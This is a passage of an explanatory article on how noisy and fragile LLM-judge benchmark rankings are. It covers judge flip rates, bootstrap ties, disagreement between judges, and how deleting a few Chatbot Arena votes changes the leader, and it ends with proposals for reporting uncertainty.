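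Haiku's near-perfect repeatability deserves some doubt. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, its flip rate was 2.9%, about 20 times higher than in the main experiment. The pilot used a different verdict format and compared two Gemini models with each other, which may have produced more close calls than comparisons with an old GPT-4. Ayyagari also did not prevent the provider from reusing stored verdicts, which would lower the measured flip rates. The Gemini judge ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, so its flip rates may differ at its normal settings.

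OpenAI's models also give inconsistent verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. At the default temperature, 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the answer order between repeats, so position bias accounts for some of these changes.

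### Why rankings move less than verdicts

Random flips partly cancel out when a leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts. If a judge picks the system's answer with probability p on some prompt, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single verdict is half of that. With a flip rate f and N prompts, judge noise therefore gives the win rate a standard error of about:

√(f / 2N)

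For Gemini, that is 0.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.6 on AlpacaEval. The formula assumes that flips on different prompts are independent. The true figure is a little smaller because some flips are into or out of a tie.

The formula fits the results for one pair of models whose order changed between Gemini's runs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. Judge noise gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points should reverse in a little over a third of runs, and it reversed in four of the ten.

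No judge ever changed its top system or moved a system across the 50% win rate. Gemini's top three and top five contained the same systems in all ten runs on both benchmarks. But on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how exact ties are broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%.

On Arena-Hard, the flip rates don't support Ayyagari's explanation that these changes come from noisier judges. Sonnet 4.5 flipped barely more often than Gemini, and Sonnet 4.6 flipped less often. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because the systems in fifth and sixth place were almost level. A top group's stability depends at least as much on the gap between its last system and the next one down as on the judge.

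Kendall's τ between two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard averaged 0.96 for Gemini, 0.98 for Haiku, 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6. There were ten systems, so on average at most about two of the 45 pairs changed order between runs. The two least similar runs had a τ of 0.69, or about seven reversed pairs. A new tie rule that reversed one or two pairs would therefore change the ranking no more than an ordinary repeat run could.

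### What another set of prompts would change

Repeat runs can't show how much a ranking depends on the choice of prompts, because every run uses the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between runs on the same prompt

Even with a perfectly consistent judge, win rates would have sampling error because verdicts vary between prompts. At a 50% win rate without ties, the total variance of a verdict is 0.25, of which Gemini's flips on Arena-Hard contribute about 0.025. Eliminating those flips would reduce the standard error over 500 prompts only from 2.24 points to 2.12. Judge noise matters somewhat more when comparing two systems, because some of the variation between prompts cancels.

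Ayyagari measured both effects with a bootstrap. In each of 20,000 trials, a program drew a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, picked one of the ten runs for each, and recalculated the systems' scores. Two neighbours in the ranking count as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the trials. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable when the program varied only the prompts, only the runs, or both.

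| Benchmark | Judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems are effectively tied, and just as many would be tied if the judge gave the same verdicts on every run. Judge noise alone can make a few pairs impossible to separate, but nearly all of these are pairs that 500 or 805 prompts can't separate anyway. These counts depend on how close the ten systems are, so a leaderboard with wider gaps would have fewer ties.

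Because the judge grades the same stored answers each time, these runs don't measure how much the quality of a system's answers varies when it is asked the same question again. On the benchmarks Wang examined, most of which have correct answers, this variation usually contributed more to the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected more than one set of answers from each model and had its judges grade each set three times. The standard deviation of scores was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large between sets of answers as between gradings of the same set. Ayyagari's figures therefore understate how much scores would change if the full benchmark were repeated.

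### Four judges and fifteen expected orderings

A repeatable judge isn't necessarily a good one, since a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges from nine developers at temperature zero and found milder position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B both had repeat reliability above 0.95, yet one answer position won about 63% of Flash's verdicts and 69% of Qwen's.

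Ayyagari always showed the baseline first, so position bias could have shifted every system's score. The risk seems small for the main judge. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall position bias, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had only a slight one.

Changing the judge moved the ranking much more than repeating a run did, at least on Arena-Hard:

| Judges compared | Arena-Hard τ | Reversed pairs (of 45) | AlpacaEval τ | Reversed pairs (of 45) |
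|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | – | – |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | – | – |

Judges agreed much more on AlpacaEval (0.87 to 0.96) than Gemini and the Sonnet judges did on Arena-Hard (0.42 to 0.64). Part of the difference comes from leaving out Sonnet 4.6, the judge that disagreed most, because Ayyagari stopped its AlpacaEval run early to limit spending. But Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 judged both benchmarks, and they also disagreed far more on Arena-Hard.

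A length limit cut off about 13% of the systems' answers on Arena-Hard but barely affected those on AlpacaEval. Some judges may penalize unfinished answers more than others do, which could partly explain the low τ values on Arena-Hard. To check this, Ayyagari would need to regenerate the cut-off answers and have them judged again.

Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings that a reader might expect, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro above Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nine came from how developers position their models, four from public leaderboards and two from Ayyagari's guesses. An ordering passed only if it held in all ten runs. Twelve passed with Gemini as the judge, and eight passed with every judge used to test them.

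That drop from twelve to eight is less dramatic than it sounds, because adding judges can only lower the count. The four lost orderings failed in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.5 above Haiku 4.5 failed in one of Sonnet 4.5's ten runs.
- Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 was close to a coin flip, holding in five of Haiku's runs and four of each Sonnet judge's.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite failed in all of Haiku's runs, though one of two length corrections restored it.
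- Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B failed in every run of all three Claude judges. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro itself ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro higher, which may be self-preference or another effect of the unfinished answers.

One of the three orderings that failed under Gemini is between the two Llama models. In the other two, every judge preferred the lower-ranked system. One of these put Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B on AlpacaEval, where Opus's answers were 43% shorter, and some judges reversed their preference after a length correction. If an ordering has to hold only in a majority of each judge's runs, ten of the 15 survive. Holding in all ten runs doesn't make an ordering statistically secure, because a highly repeatable judge will reproduce even a tiny lead on the same prompts every time.

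### Removing a few votes

Another test of a ranking is how few comparisons need to be deleted to change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to several arenas in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

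In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and both deleted votes were losses by one of them to much weaker open models. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence on the fitted strengths is proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss affects the fitted strengths nine times as much as a win.

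The last column of the table shows the same test with Arena's interval-based ranks, which allow several models to share first place. It gives the number of deletions that changed which models were in first place.

| Data | Comparisons | To change the top model | To change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
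| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The method can miss smaller sets, so these numbers are upper limits. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's stability to its expert voters and carefully written questions. MT-Bench also ranks only six models, so wider gaps between them may be part of the reason.

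In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, study co-author Tamara Broderick suggests that the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". That could be true of these two votes, but random mistakes rarely fall on the votes that decide first place. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77% of trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in every trial.

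The tiny percentages also exaggerate the problem. If two models split N votes about evenly, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√N, and deleting k of one model's losses raises its win rate by about 0.5k/N. Deleting √N losses therefore shifts the result by one standard error. That is 1% of the votes when N is 10,000, but only 0.1% when N is a million. On a large arena, deleting a carefully chosen fraction of a percent of the votes can therefore erase even a solid lead.

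Deleting only two of the 57,477 votes changed the leader, mainly because the top two models were tied. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. Without the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, reanalysed the same votes and needed to delete five or reverse three to change the leader. Across seven datasets, reversing two models' order so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores alone. Thirty random changes hardly affected τ. Retiring a model can have a larger effect. Removing the most influential model and all its votes from the Chatbot Arena data changed the ranks of 28 other models,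 one of them by ten places.

### Reporting uncertainty and what it costs

Ayyagari proposes that leaderboards run each judge at least five times, publish every run's scores and report how often verdicts flip. They should also use judges from at least two model families and mark adjacent models in the ranking as tied when a bootstrap can't separate them. A paper that introduces a new method should report the probability that it beats its direct competitor.

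Repeating runs and adding a second judge are inexpensive for a single leaderboard entry. Ayyagari's experiment cost about $5,000 for roughly half a million judgments, or about one cent each. At that price, five runs of AlpacaEval would cost about $40 per system with one judge and $80 with two. The cost matters more to someone tuning a prompt or a training setting, who may need to evaluate hundreds of versions.

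Five runs improve accuracy only slightly, though. For a system with a win rate near 50% on Arena-Hard and Gemini as the judge, they would reduce the standard error from 2.24 points to about 2.15. Using the same 2,500 judgments on 2,500 different prompts would reduce it to 1.0, although the systems would have to answer the extra prompts. Two complete runs are enough to estimate a judge's average flip rate, since ten systems on Arena-Hard provide 5,000 comparisons.

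Repeats are more useful to developers who rely on individual verdicts, such as those choosing training examples. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeats 87% of the time. Reaching 95% took a majority vote over 11 repeats, and even 50 were too few for the least stable questions.

The bootstrap is the most practical of the proposed rules because it needs only the verdicts a leaderboard already has. It should compare two systems on the same resampled prompts. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap produces too many ties, because it ignores that both systems tend to do badly on the same prompts. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if each score has its own error bar, but by only 8 if the analyst compares them problem by problem. If the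 analyst also averages each model's results over many attempts, the required gap falls to between 2 and 4 points.
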